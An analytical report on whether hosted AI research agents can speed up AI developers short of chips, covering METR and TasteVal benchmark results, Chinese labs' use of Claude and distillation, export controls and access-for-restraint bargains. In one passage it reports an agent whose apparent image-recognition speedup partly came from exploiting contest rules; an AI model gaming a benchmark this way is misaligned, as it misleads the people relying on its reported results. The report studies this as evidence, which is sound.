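In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress. Agents make more progress than humans on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. This assumes that agents start fast but run out of improvements sooner than people do. METR had found that pattern in 2024 with RE-Bench, on tasks such as optimizing a kernel (a small program that runs on a GPU) and fine-tuning GPT-2.

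To estimate the cost of human work, METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. Both methods gave very roughly 16 hours of labor, or about $2,500, for each 1% improvement. METR then had six models start from the March 2026 record. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on model use and chips, with constant access to 32 H100s.

| Model | Verified speedup | Expenditure horizon | Horizon if 1% costs $1,000 of labor | Horizon if 1% costs $10,000 of labor |
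|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $3,300 | $120 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $2,300 | $160 | $9,400 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains were noise. The two best models matched only one or two typical human contributions. The contest's maintainer described their changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

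The horizons depend heavily on the estimated cost of human labor, as the last two columns show, but the speedups are small regardless of that estimate. The agents stalled even with 32 GPUs, so more chips would probably not have helped them much. The human contributors mostly worked on a single GPU, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The experiment version of the scarce-compute argument therefore looks wrong on this problem. A recipient with few chips could do well if it had excellent researchers, but the agents weren't that good in July.

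The agents were also wasteful. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most runs' cost, so at its horizon Opus 4.8 had spent around $2,000 on chips for each 1% of speedup. The two contributors together spent $6,000 to $8,000 on chips for 25 records. If those records averaged 1.6% each, like the six METR asked about in detail, people needed less than $200 worth of chips per 1%. This rough comparison suggests that the agents used about ten times as much compute for the same progress. METR thinks its set-up encouraged the waste because the GPUs were always available. A recipient would have to give its agents a strict compute budget, as *TasteVal* does.

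### What the agents cost beside the experiments

The share of the cost that goes to running the agents varies widely. The next table compares the cost of running them with the cost of the chips for the experiments.

| Experiment | Cost of running the agents | Cost of experiment chips |
|---|---|---|
| *TasteVal*, one run with Opus 5.5 | about $180 | about $100 |
| Rank and colleagues, Opus 4.6 on all 28 tasks | $600–750 | up to $840 |
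| Chen and colleagues, one kind of misbehavior | up to $960 | about $225 |
| METR, one $10,000 run | $1,000–3,000 | $7,000–9,000 |

The *TasteVal* row splits a published total of $282 using an assumed price of $2.50 for each of the 40 GPU-hours. The row for Chen and colleagues is based on the assumptions that all five agents ran for 48 hours at the published rate of about $4 an hour and that a GPU costs $3 an hour. It leaves out the chips used to score the results.

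People cost far more than either. An expert's run in *TasteVal* averaged $9,123, almost all of it salary, and Opus 5.5 did better work for about a thirtieth of that. For a recipient short of money as well as chips, this saving may be the largest benefit, although cheap open-weight agents offer much of it too.

The agents in the first three rows cost about as much as the experiments or more. Those in the Dublin project used only around 1% as much chip time as the experiments. If inference costs the provider 60% of the API price, running Opus 5.5 in *TasteVal* takes about as much compute as the experiments. A recipient that had been running an equally good agent on its own chips could therefore run twice as many experiments by having a provider host the agent.

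That gain shrinks as experiments grow. An agent needs roughly as many tokens to plan and interpret a training run on a thousand chips as on one, so its share of the total compute becomes tiny. Hosting the agent abroad frees the largest share of chips when experiments are small, and those are the experiments a compute-poor developer can most easily run already.

### Whether more agents keep helping

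None of these experiments holds the chips constant and varies only the number of agents, which would be the cleanest test. In the study by Chen and colleagues, more agents would have used more GPUs, and in METR's runs a larger budget meant more chip time as well as more thinking. But several results show the effect of adding labor to a single GPU.

One way to add labor is to make a single agent think longer. *TasteVal* tested a version of Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments. This version was 1.38 times as compute-efficient as the ordinary version at its highest setting, though the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no gain. It wrote down numerical predictions before its experiments, set conditions for stopping them early and searched the literature more widely. The extra work raised the cost of a run by 53%, or roughly $140, while 38% more time on an H100 would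 cost about $38. A recipient that can rent more chips should therefore do that instead, but extra thinking may be worth the money for one that can't.

More time helps agents up to a point. In *PostTrainBench*, their average scores were 10% to 12% after one hour. Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Rank and colleagues also tried 20-hour runs but dropped them because the agents often quit before the tenth hour. Newer models keep improving for longer. In *TasteVal*, 21% of GPT-5's runs improved their result after the 30th GPU-hour, compared with 43% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. This fits the one-time jumps in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model.

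Dividing the work among several agents produced a clearer gain. *TrainExplorer* used one GLM-5.2 agent to propose ideas, another to build and run the experiments, and a third to work out why the results had changed. A planning agent first chose promising strategies from a library of over 300 papers. On the same GPU budget, the team scored 39.0%, compared with 31.7% for a single GLM-5.2 agent. The team also outscored GPT-5.6 Sol working alone.

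Most of that gain seems to come from better organization rather than more agents. A single agent tended to keep refining its first strategy, and it often changed several things at once, which made it unclear which change had worked. In tests on one small model, the full system scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the planning step and 34.2% without the rule of changing one component at a time. A recipient could copy both practices with open-weight agents, so it doesn't need a provider for this kind of improvement.

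Agents may also benefit from reading each other's work. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where their five agents shared results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy instead of 23.3%. The researchers ran each condition only once, so the difference could be luck.

Copies of one model have similar ideas, which probably limits the value of adding more copies. In the same study, 98% of the methods against sycophancy relied on one basic technique. However, giving the five agents different human ideas to start from did not improve their results, and runs with more varied ideas did not score higher.

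More thinking and better organization both seem to improve results when the chips are fixed. This is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of substitution of zero between labor and experiments, at least for small experiments. The gains are modest, about 20% to 40% in these cases, and there is too little evidence to estimate how quickly they would shrink with ten or a hundred times as many agents.

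### From small models to large ones

A recipient that wants to compete with leading developers needs findings that hold for large models, and some findings from small-scale experiments do. Muon, a method for updating a model's parameters during training, came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. METR (2026) notes that developers have since used it for GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models. People rather than agents invented Muon, but the example shows that a contest requiring little compute can produce something valuable to a developer who is short of it.

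The agents' best methods in Chen and colleagues' study still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had used, but that increase is small compared with the thousandfold jump in the earlier example of near-frontier experiments. The agents needed several benchmarks for each problem, because improving the score on only one did not produce a method that generalized.

In another Anthropic study, agents investigated how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers took about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, with about $18,000 of compute. But Anthropic reports that the result "didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models".

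Agents can sometimes avoid the problem by working on the large model directly. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The data set that produced the 65% score had only about 2,400 examples. A recipient with a large open-weight model could try something similar without training one from scratch, though it would still need enough chips to fine-tune and test the model.

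Inventing a better way to train large models from scratch is harder, because even checking a result is expensive. METR re-ran each claimed NanoGPT improvement at least 40 times to separate real gains from noise, which was practical because a run takes under two minutes. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports 200 re-runs of a solution in a similar image-recognition contest, and an audit found that part of the apparent speedup came from exploiting the rules. Nobody can repeat a frontier training run 40 times, and METR points out that the effect of a new training method may not be clear until a developer has spent millions of dollars on compute.

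Agents therefore need to be more careful about evidence when experiments are large, and this is one of their weaknesses. In the *TasteVal* transcripts, the strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Accepting a false improvement wastes a few GPU-hours when tests are small, but a recipient that put one into its main training run could lose months of its compute.

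### Choosing among expensive tests

When each experiment takes little compute, agents can succeed by trial and error. In METR's test, GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its solution. The recipient in the earlier example could run only 33 near-frontier experiments a year, so its agents would have to recognize good ideas before testing them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this ability with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers scored proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test includes only proposal pairs in which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Models had to pick the proposal the researchers preferred. In August 2026 the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for a human researcher. Opus 5 and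 GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as chance.

If the recipient had to choose between two proposals for each of its 33 experiments, Fable 5 would pick the researchers' favorite about 20 times and a human about 25 times, compared with 16 or 17 times by chance. The models' scores have margins of error of around ten percentage points, so they are weak evidence of which model is best. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would succeed. Baig and colleagues used only proposals about safety.

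*IdeaTaste* (2026) provides further evidence for this. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The proposals had similar topics and methods to the papers but rarely the same concrete approaches. When experts rated the work without knowing which proposals came from AI, the AI proposals fell furthest below the human work on chance of success.

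Models do better once they have some results to work with. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course in real projects and asked models for the next step. A judge model, given each project's outcome, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when the human choice was poor, this doesn't mean the model has better judgment overall.

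The success of Opus 5.5 in *TasteVal* also depended on quick feedback, with results typically scored in less than 10 minutes. When *TasteVal* hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that models had to devise their own measures of progress, Opus 5.0's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop is not statistically significant with so few tasks, but frontier research often lacks a clear score as well. None of the 540 solutions that *TasteVal* examined for novelty contained a component new to the literature.

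Agents may get better at predicting results, which would let a recipient skip many tests. *TasteVal* asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by around October 2030. The experiments all ran on a single GPU, however, and predicting how an idea will behave in a much larger model is a different skill. Until agents have that skill, a recipient would probably do best to let them search freely with small tests and have its own researchers help choose the few large ones.

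## What happened when compute-poor developers used foreign models

Tests on a single GPU can't show what hosted agents do for a whole company. The closest real example is China's AI developers, who are short of chips, have plenty of talented researchers and regularly use American models that run on servers abroad. The example is imperfect because American providers mostly oppose this use and have tried to stop it, which has made it less reliable, and probably less intensive, than it would be if both sides wanted it.

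### Training data, labor and chips

News reports about Chinese AI often merge three kinds of foreign help.

| Kind of help | What the developer gets | Where the computing happens |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign model's outputs as training data (distillation) | Examples for its own model to learn from | The provider's chips produce the examples, and the developer's chips train on them |
| A foreign model as a coding and research worker | Code, plans and analysis | The provider's chips run the worker, and the developer's chips run the experiments |
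| Rented foreign chips | More compute for experiments and training | The developer runs its own work in a foreign data center |

A compute-poor developer can use a foreign model to do research work, distill a foreign model, or rent chips, but only the first involves a hosted research agent. Distillation can improve the developer's model without speeding up its research, and rented chips directly relieve the shortage that hosted labor is supposed to work around. When a Chinese model improves quickly, any of the three could be the reason.

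Distillation is the most heavily documented way these developers have used foreign models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and built 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to teams short of compute because they can keep reusing the answer to one expensive query.

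American companies and officials allege distillation on a much larger scale. Anthropic has accused several Chinese developers of distillation, and in July the Trump administration accused one of them, Moonshot, of using it to copy from Anthropic, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). In September three US security agencies said that six Chinese companies had extracted "capabilities worth billions" since 2024. China's foreign ministry called this "groundless", according to Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026). China's commerce ministry answered that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

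Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The evidence on rented chips comes mostly from the press. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) found that six Chinese developers had plans to rent from Chinese cloud companies and to build data centers, but found no mention of foreign clouds. That is weak evidence either way, since a company has little reason to mention foreign clouds in a job advertisement.

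### Claude as a worker in Chinese laboratories

Nathan Lambert, an American AI researcher, visited most of China's leading AI laboratories in spring 2026, including Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba's Qwen team. He writes in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* that the researchers all mentioned building with Claude. Some also brought up their own companies' coding tools, such as those for Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM models. OpenAI's Codex came up surprisingly rarely.

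In ChinAI's *Claude Code's Future in China?*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding quotes the writer Afra Wang, who met a few dozen AI developers in and around Shanghai and Hangzhou in January 2026. None of them used Chinese coding tools, and they mentioned Claude more than any other model. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarizes reporting that ByteDance and Ant also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

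Many of these people could have used their own employer's models at work, so their preference suggests that Claude was noticeably better. But none of the accounts measures how much work Claude did or whether research went faster. The accounts also describe researchers directing coding tools, which are closer to agents that write and debug experiments than to agents that decide which experiments to run.

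The organizations using Claude also had a lot of labor already. Student interns do much of the core work at China's leading laboratories, according to Interconnected, a newsletter whose author was on the same trip. They stay for a year or two and have full access to data and compute. Wu and colleagues found that Chinese developers ask for an average of 1.6 years of experience, while American developers ask for 5.5. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after Epoch AI adjusts for purchasing power.

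Junior staff are cheap and chips are scarce in China, so a Chinese laboratory probably has more researchers per chip than an American one. An extra worker who can code is therefore worth less to it. It may have a greater need for experienced judgment about which experiments to run, but the *TASTE* results suggest that agents are still weak at this.

Lambert found the laboratories desperate for more Nvidia chips, and writes that the shortage limits everyone's progress. This fits the worked example, in which a recipient with plenty of hosted labor gains far more from doubling its chips than from doubling its labor. But it isn't a measurement, because a laboratory short of chips would probably say the same whether or not Claude had doubled its speed.

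The visits also suggest that hosting agents abroad would free chips that Chinese laboratories couldn't easily use for their largest experiments. Researchers spoke well of Huawei's chips for inference but wanted Nvidia's for training. Wu and colleagues' best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, the long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. A laboratory running its agents at home would presumably run many of them on Huawei chips, so moving the agents abroad would free those chips.

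The freed chips would still have some value. Z.ai trained GLM-Image, a 16-billion-parameter image generator, entirely on domestic chips, and Wu and colleagues think developers also use such chips for post-training large models. But the earlier estimate that hosting might allow 1.2 to 1.4 times as many experiments assumed all chips were interchangeable, so it is probably too high for a Chinese developer.

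### How large the compute gap is

Published estimates of the gap measure quite different things.

| What the estimate compares | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 with that of MiniMax and Z.ai combined | More than 10 times | Epoch AI |
| Huawei's chip output in 2026 with Nvidia's, by processing power | 4%, falling to 2% in 2027 | Analysis cited by Anthropic |
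| Compute available to the US with that available to China's AI sector, if the US tightens its controls | About 11 times | Study cited by Anthropic |
| US compute with the world total | 74% | White House report cited by Osmonbekov |
| Compute owned by five large US technology companies with the world total, end of 2025 | 71%, up from 63% in early 2024 | Epoch AI |

The most relevant ratio here is a Chinese developer's research compute to that of a leading American one, and none of these figures measures it. The production figure overstates the gap because Chinese developers also use American chips. The ownership figures include much compute unrelated to frontier research. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading laboratories.

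The company comparison is closest, but MiniMax and Z.ai are startups with far fewer resources than Alibaba and ByteDance. A tenfold gap is a reasonable round number for the startups but could be quite wrong for the larger companies.

A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute has to keep acquiring chips just to stay at a tenth. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the leaders grow at that rate and the developer adds nothing, the tenfold gap becomes 33-fold in a year. In April 2026 Epoch AI tentatively guessed that the overall gap between American and Chinese AI hadn't changed much so far, but saw reasons for it to widen over the next two or three years. It quotes Tang Jie of Z.ai, who had recently said that the gap may be "actually widening".

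### Can a developer with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Epoch AI's April essay considers three ways compute-poor developers might make up for their shortage of chips, and evaluates each by whether it helps them much more than it helps compute-rich developers.

Scarce compute gives a developer a reason to take risks on methods that save it. DeepSeek, for example, invented MLA, a form of attention that needs less memory, and GRPO, a method of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A leading company might hesitate to try something equally risky in a training run many times larger. But the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for talent, and some methods save more compute at larger scale. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer. It concludes that compute-rich developers probably have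 the advantage in finding better methods faster.

Copying the leaders' methods can be quick. A small academic team came fairly close to Google DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with little public information to go on. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. One of them, DeepSeek's R1, may have needed only a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

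But the leaders can copy too, especially from developers that publish their models. A copy also takes perhaps three months to train, and the leaders keep improving their models in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't remove the need for experiments. Epoch AI doubts that copying comes close to closing a tenfold gap.

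**Using the leaders' models.** Epoch AI finds this the most promising of the three, and nearly all its evidence is about distillation. DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller Qwen models, with these results on two mathematics tests (AIME and MATH) and a test of graduate-level science (GPQA):

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
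| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the benchmark. Without distillation, a model would need several times as much pre-training compute to get the same score on GPQA, and hundreds of times as much or more on MATH. Epoch AI suspects that such large savings reflect the choice of benchmark, so it also looks for models that perform well on many benchmarks. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed others of its size with a sixth as much training data, but its developers combined distillation with other methods, so distillation alone accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they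 were distilled from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks.

Distillation doesn't take much data either. The R1 experiment used around 4 billion tokens. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax had more than 10 million exchanges with Claude, which might contain 100 billion tokens.

Epoch AI gives several reasons not to expect too much of distillation. Small models can't absorb everything a large one can do, distilled models may be tuned to particular benchmarks, and the leaders can withhold their best models. Strong reasoning also seems to require a lot of reinforcement learning, for which the developer still needs compute.

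Overall, Epoch AI weakly guesses that using the leaders' models narrows a tenfold gap by "several times" without closing it. A fourfold saving, for example, would still leave a 2.5-fold gap. Even with all three routes, the developer probably can't compete at the frontier, although Epoch AI doesn't rule it out.

The essay gives no estimate for hosted labor and discusses AI workers only as an advantage for the leaders, who can run more of them. But its test is easy to apply to hosted labor. The leaders already have AI workers, so a recipient that gets access to them gains something its rivals aren't gaining at the same time. That could narrow the gap once. After that, each new model helps both sides, and the leader usually gets it first.

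### What would count as evidence that hosted labor helped

One sign that foreign models helped would be faster progress with the same compute. A rough calculation suggests that Chinese developers are closer to the frontier than their chips alone would predict. Suppose the leaders' training compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as the world's AI capacity does, and better algorithms make each chip 3.5 times as effective each year. The leaders' effective compute then grows about 11.5-fold a year, so a developer with equally good algorithms and a tenth of the chips would be about 11 months behind.

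Lambert puts Chinese models three to nine months behind the American frontier. On the same assumptions, that lag corresponds to roughly two to six times less effective compute, rather than ten. Hosted labor could account for part of the difference, but so could distillation, rented chips, tuning to benchmarks or better algorithms, just as easily. The real gap in training compute may also be smaller than tenfold.

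Better algorithms are a serious rival explanation. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that Chinese laboratories had found ways to make attention about ten times less complex to compute. (Attention is the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to the others.) Agents may have helped with some recent work, but DeepSeek published MLA and GRPO in 2024, before Claude Code existed. Chinese researchers were evidently good at saving compute before they had hosted agents, so their efficiency is not in itself evidence that the agents helped.

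The timing doesn't settle the question either. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the lag of open models, many of which are Chinese, as roughly constant. The lag should have shrunk as Chinese developers adopted coding agents if the agents had given them a large advantage. But American companies adopted agents over the same period, so a constant lag is consistent with agents helping both sides equally or helping neither.

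A better test would be whether a developer slows down after losing access to foreign models while its chips stay the same. Alibaba's case is close to this. TechRadar's *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* reports that the company banned employees from using Claude Code from July 10, 2026, citing security, and told them to use its own assistant, Qoder. The ban followed the discovery that Claude Code contained hidden code for identifying Chinese users. The new US restrictions on overseas compute took effect on November 19, so for about nineteen weeks Alibaba had officially given up Claude but did not yet face those restrictions.

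Alibaba's staff switched to another AI tool instead of going back to working without AI, so any slowdown would show how much a better hosted model adds to the open-weight baseline. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) describes other Chinese technology firms also rapidly adopting local tools, including Qoder and ByteDance's Trae.

Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after comparison of Alibaba's research, and one would be hard to interpret for several reasons:

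- It is unclear how far Claude use really fell. ChinAI cites a market report that gives Qoder 47.6% of China's AI coding market, but Ding suspects that the figure reflects what companies have officially adopted, which may differ from what their programmers use.
- Nineteen weeks is less than the usual six months between major releases at Moonshot. If Alibaba has a similar cycle, its next big model might show little effect because much of the work came before the ban.
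- The replacement may be nearly good enough. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures AI use, told Osmonbekov that recent GLM and Kimi models handle around 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks "reasonably well", at a fifth of the cost of American models. Those are ordinary business tasks, and AI research may be harder.

If Alibaba's research didn't slow down, that would show only that Claude added little to what Chinese agents could already do, not that AI labor is useless to a developer short of chips.

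### Why late 2026 blurs the test

By November, American companies had become better at preventing distillation, and the US government had restricted Chinese access to chips abroad. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the two as a simultaneous clampdown. A Reuters report later that month gives the first details of the clampdown's effects on particular models.

Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date partly because of more effective safeguards against distillation, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The source said the chip rule could delay the launch to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

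This looks like the slowdown the test requires, but it mostly concerns training data. Z.ai may have lost examples to train on while its researchers kept all their coding help. The safeguards may also have made it harder to get work done with American models, in which case both losses contributed to the delay. The chip rule then adds a third loss before the effects of the first two are clear.

If labor and experiments are complements, a laboratory that loses chips also gets less out of its agents, so losing both does less harm than the two separate losses combined. Anthropic argues that a developer needs some minimum amount of compute to distill models effectively, so a chip restriction could also reduce distillation even if providers changed nothing.

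GLM-5.4, Z.ai's other November release, is a small piece of evidence in the opposite direction. It builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and Z.ai says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that holds up, the company got a large improvement from better ideas without waiting for its larger model. Z.ai hasn't said how much of the work agents did, or which agents, so this is evidence for the value of research labor in general, not of hosted agents in particular.

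Comparing companies in different circumstances over the next year could help separate the causes. A developer that trains at home but relied on Claude would lose mainly labor, while one that trains abroad and uses its own coding tools would lose mainly chips. To make the comparison, outsiders would need to know how much each company relied on foreign chips and foreign models, and companies rarely disclose either.

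The Business Times reports that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and, according to unnamed people, expects this to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. That complete loss hasn't happened, but the forecast suggests that Moonshot doesn't expect its researchers and their agents to make up for the missing chips.

How pessimistic this is about labor depends on what share of Moonshot's compute is overseas. Suppose releases take twice as long because research effort halves. If labor can't replace compute at all, Moonshot would have to lose half its chips for that to happen. In the Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights, it would have to lose three-quarters of them.

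Moonshot hasn't published what share of its compute is abroad. If it is half, the forecast that the interval would double fits the experiment version of the scarce-compute argument very well. If it is nine-tenths, an interval that only doubled would imply that labor can make up for a large part of the loss. The forecast also covers the final training run, which would take longer on fewer chips however good the research was.

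## What provider terms, export rules and proposed bargains allow

Chinese laboratories have mostly used American models against the providers' wishes. A willing provider, perhaps supplying research agents in return for some restraint, could offer more labor and a more reliable service than unauthorized use does. It would also set the conditions of use, which might matter as much as the quality of the agents.

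### Trading access for restraint

According to GovAI, a leading AI state or company could share three things: resources for developing AI, access to finished AI systems, or part of the income from AI. Sharing resources helps other countries build their own AI, but it also spreads technology with military uses and could slow progress at the frontier. Sharing access may be easier to arrange but requires safeguards against malicious use. Sharing income gives recipients the most flexibility but may do little for countries that want to take part in developing AI.

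Hosted research agents are hard to classify under this scheme because they give the recipient access to a finished system but also supply technical expertise, which GovAI counts as a development resource. GovAI warns that sharing access or resources could intensify competition, but its summary of the options doesn't discuss whether access could speed up the recipient's own AI research.

The proposal for monitored access has a similar gap. The provider might also share computing capacity that the recipient could use only to run existing models, not to train new ones. That restriction addresses the risk that shared chips will train a rival model. However, a deal that provides only inference can still speed up AI research, because a research agent uses inference to produce ideas and code for training.

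*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain that deliberately strengthens the recipient. Two competitors build up knowledge through research over many periods, without knowing when discoveries will come. Discoveries bring benefits along the way, but some turn out to harm both sides. The first to reach a major milestone, such as transformative AI, gains a large advantage. In the bargain, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares some of its other discoveries.

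An invented example shows why sharing discoveries can work when payment doesn't. Suppose the leader is two years from the milestone and the laggard is three. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, a year later the leader is one year away and the laggard is still three. The laggard can no longer credibly threaten to rejoin the race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the deal. A single large payment in advance doesn't work either, because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader instead shares a year's worth of discoveries, the laggard is two years away and can still threaten to race.

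Whether the pact holds depends on the gap between the two sides and on what they stand to gain. When small, near-term advances in AI bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. When those advances are more valuable and the stakes of reaching the milestone first are high, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to make a deal. In some cases, the pact holds only if the gap is neither too large nor too small. Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect. For example, Stafford and Trager point out that a leader probably can't hide a discovery if it turns that discovery into a product.

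Stafford and Trager do not consider hosted agents, but their model implies a trade-off when applied to them. If the agents may only do work such as hospital scheduling, the laggard ends the year no closer to the milestone, just as if it had taken money. If they may do AI research, the laggard keeps the results and remains a credible competitor. So the terms that best protect the provider's lead also give the laggard the least reason to trust that the provider will keep its side of the deal.

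If scarce compute prevents a lagging developer with a tenth of the leader's chips from making use of more research labor, its threat to race is also weak, and the leader has little reason to offer it much.

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could develop the weapons and only nine have, although alliances also account for some of the restraint, and critics worry that the civilian help spread weapons technology. The comparison is less reassuring for AI research because compliance may be harder to check. Inspectors can visit an enrichment plant, but an agent that improves a hospital's software may use the same tools in much the same way as one that improves a language model.

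### How much each condition matters

The worked example can give a rough idea of how several conditions would change the recipient's research effort. A full quota is 29 units of hosted labor. As before, the elasticity is about 0.7 (ρ = −0.4) and the quantities are invented.

| Conditions | Research effort |
|---|---|
| No deal, with open-weight agents on 30% of the chips | 1.31 |
| Hosted agents for other work only | 1.38 |
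| A tenth of the full quota | 1.80 |
| Half the full quota | 2.75 |
| The full quota | 3.20 |
| The full quota, plus 1 unit of the provider's chips for experiments | 5.46 |

The quota is a fairly weak control. Halving it reduces research effort by only 14%, because the recipient's shortage of chips already limits what the extra agents can do. (With a Cobb-Douglas function, the loss would be 28%.) The provider would have to cut the quota by about 97% before the recipient did better by going back to its own agents. A provider that wants to give a recipient something useful without speeding up its AI research much can't do so by moderately reducing the quota.

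A ban on using hosted agents for AI research has a much larger effect, if it works. The second row assumes that hosted agents take over enough of the recipient's ordinary work for it to move staff into AI research, which increases its human research labor by half, and that its open-weight agents still do research on its own chips. Research effort then rises by only about 6%. But the ban has to be nearly complete, because using a tenth of the quota for AI research delivers about a quarter of the gain from using all of it.

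The provider also chooses which model to offer. Stafford and Trager suggest that a leader might share all its research up to a certain date, and a provider could likewise offer only models above a certain age. If IFP is right that open-weight models trail the frontier by around eight months, a hosted model older than that would offer little that the recipient couldn't download, so its main benefit would be the chips it frees.

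### What Anthropic and OpenAI permit

In 2025 Anthropic's commercial terms prohibited customers from using its services to build competing products, including training competing AI models, unless Anthropic expressly approved. OpenAI's business terms prohibited customers from using its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products, except for models that sort or classify data and that the customer didn't distribute. According to Reuters, in November 2026 both companies' terms still restricted using distillation to build competing models.

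These restrictions cover more than distillation. Code that an agent writes for a training run is output, and the customer is using the service even if none of the agent's text becomes training data. A developer that wants hosted agents to help build a rival to Claude or ChatGPT would therefore need a special agreement. Anthropic's terms allowed for one, and a deal that offered access in exchange for restraint would presumably be an agreement of this kind.

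Whether a project breaks the provider's terms depends largely on what counts as competing. A university that studies image-recognition networks doesn't compete with either company in any ordinary sense, but a country that trains a model for its health service might compete with Anthropic if the service would otherwise have bought Claude. Training a specialized model is therefore less likely to break the provider's terms, and it also needs less compute.

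Both companies also limit who can be a customer through published lists of supported countries, and China was on neither list in 2025. That September, Anthropic extended its ban to any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions, so a Chinese laboratory couldn't qualify through a subsidiary in Singapore.

These are all contract terms, which a provider enforces mainly by closing accounts and can change when its interests change. A state that planned its AI research around a company's standard terms would be relying on a much weaker promise than a treaty.

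### Why a ban on AI research is hard to apply

A provider sees far more of its customers' work than a chip seller does, because the code, the results and the agent's plans all pass through the provider's servers. In the Dublin project, the provider's chips processed the log of every experiment, so anyone who read the log would have known that the agent was doing AI research.

It is harder to tell from an individual task what the work is for. Experiment 21 consisted of switching off two routines in a configuration file, and fixing a failed job or speeding up a slow program looks much the same in a research laboratory as in a bank. A tool that schedules work on GPUs could serve both an animation studio and an AI developer, and the person who asks for it may not yet know who will use it.

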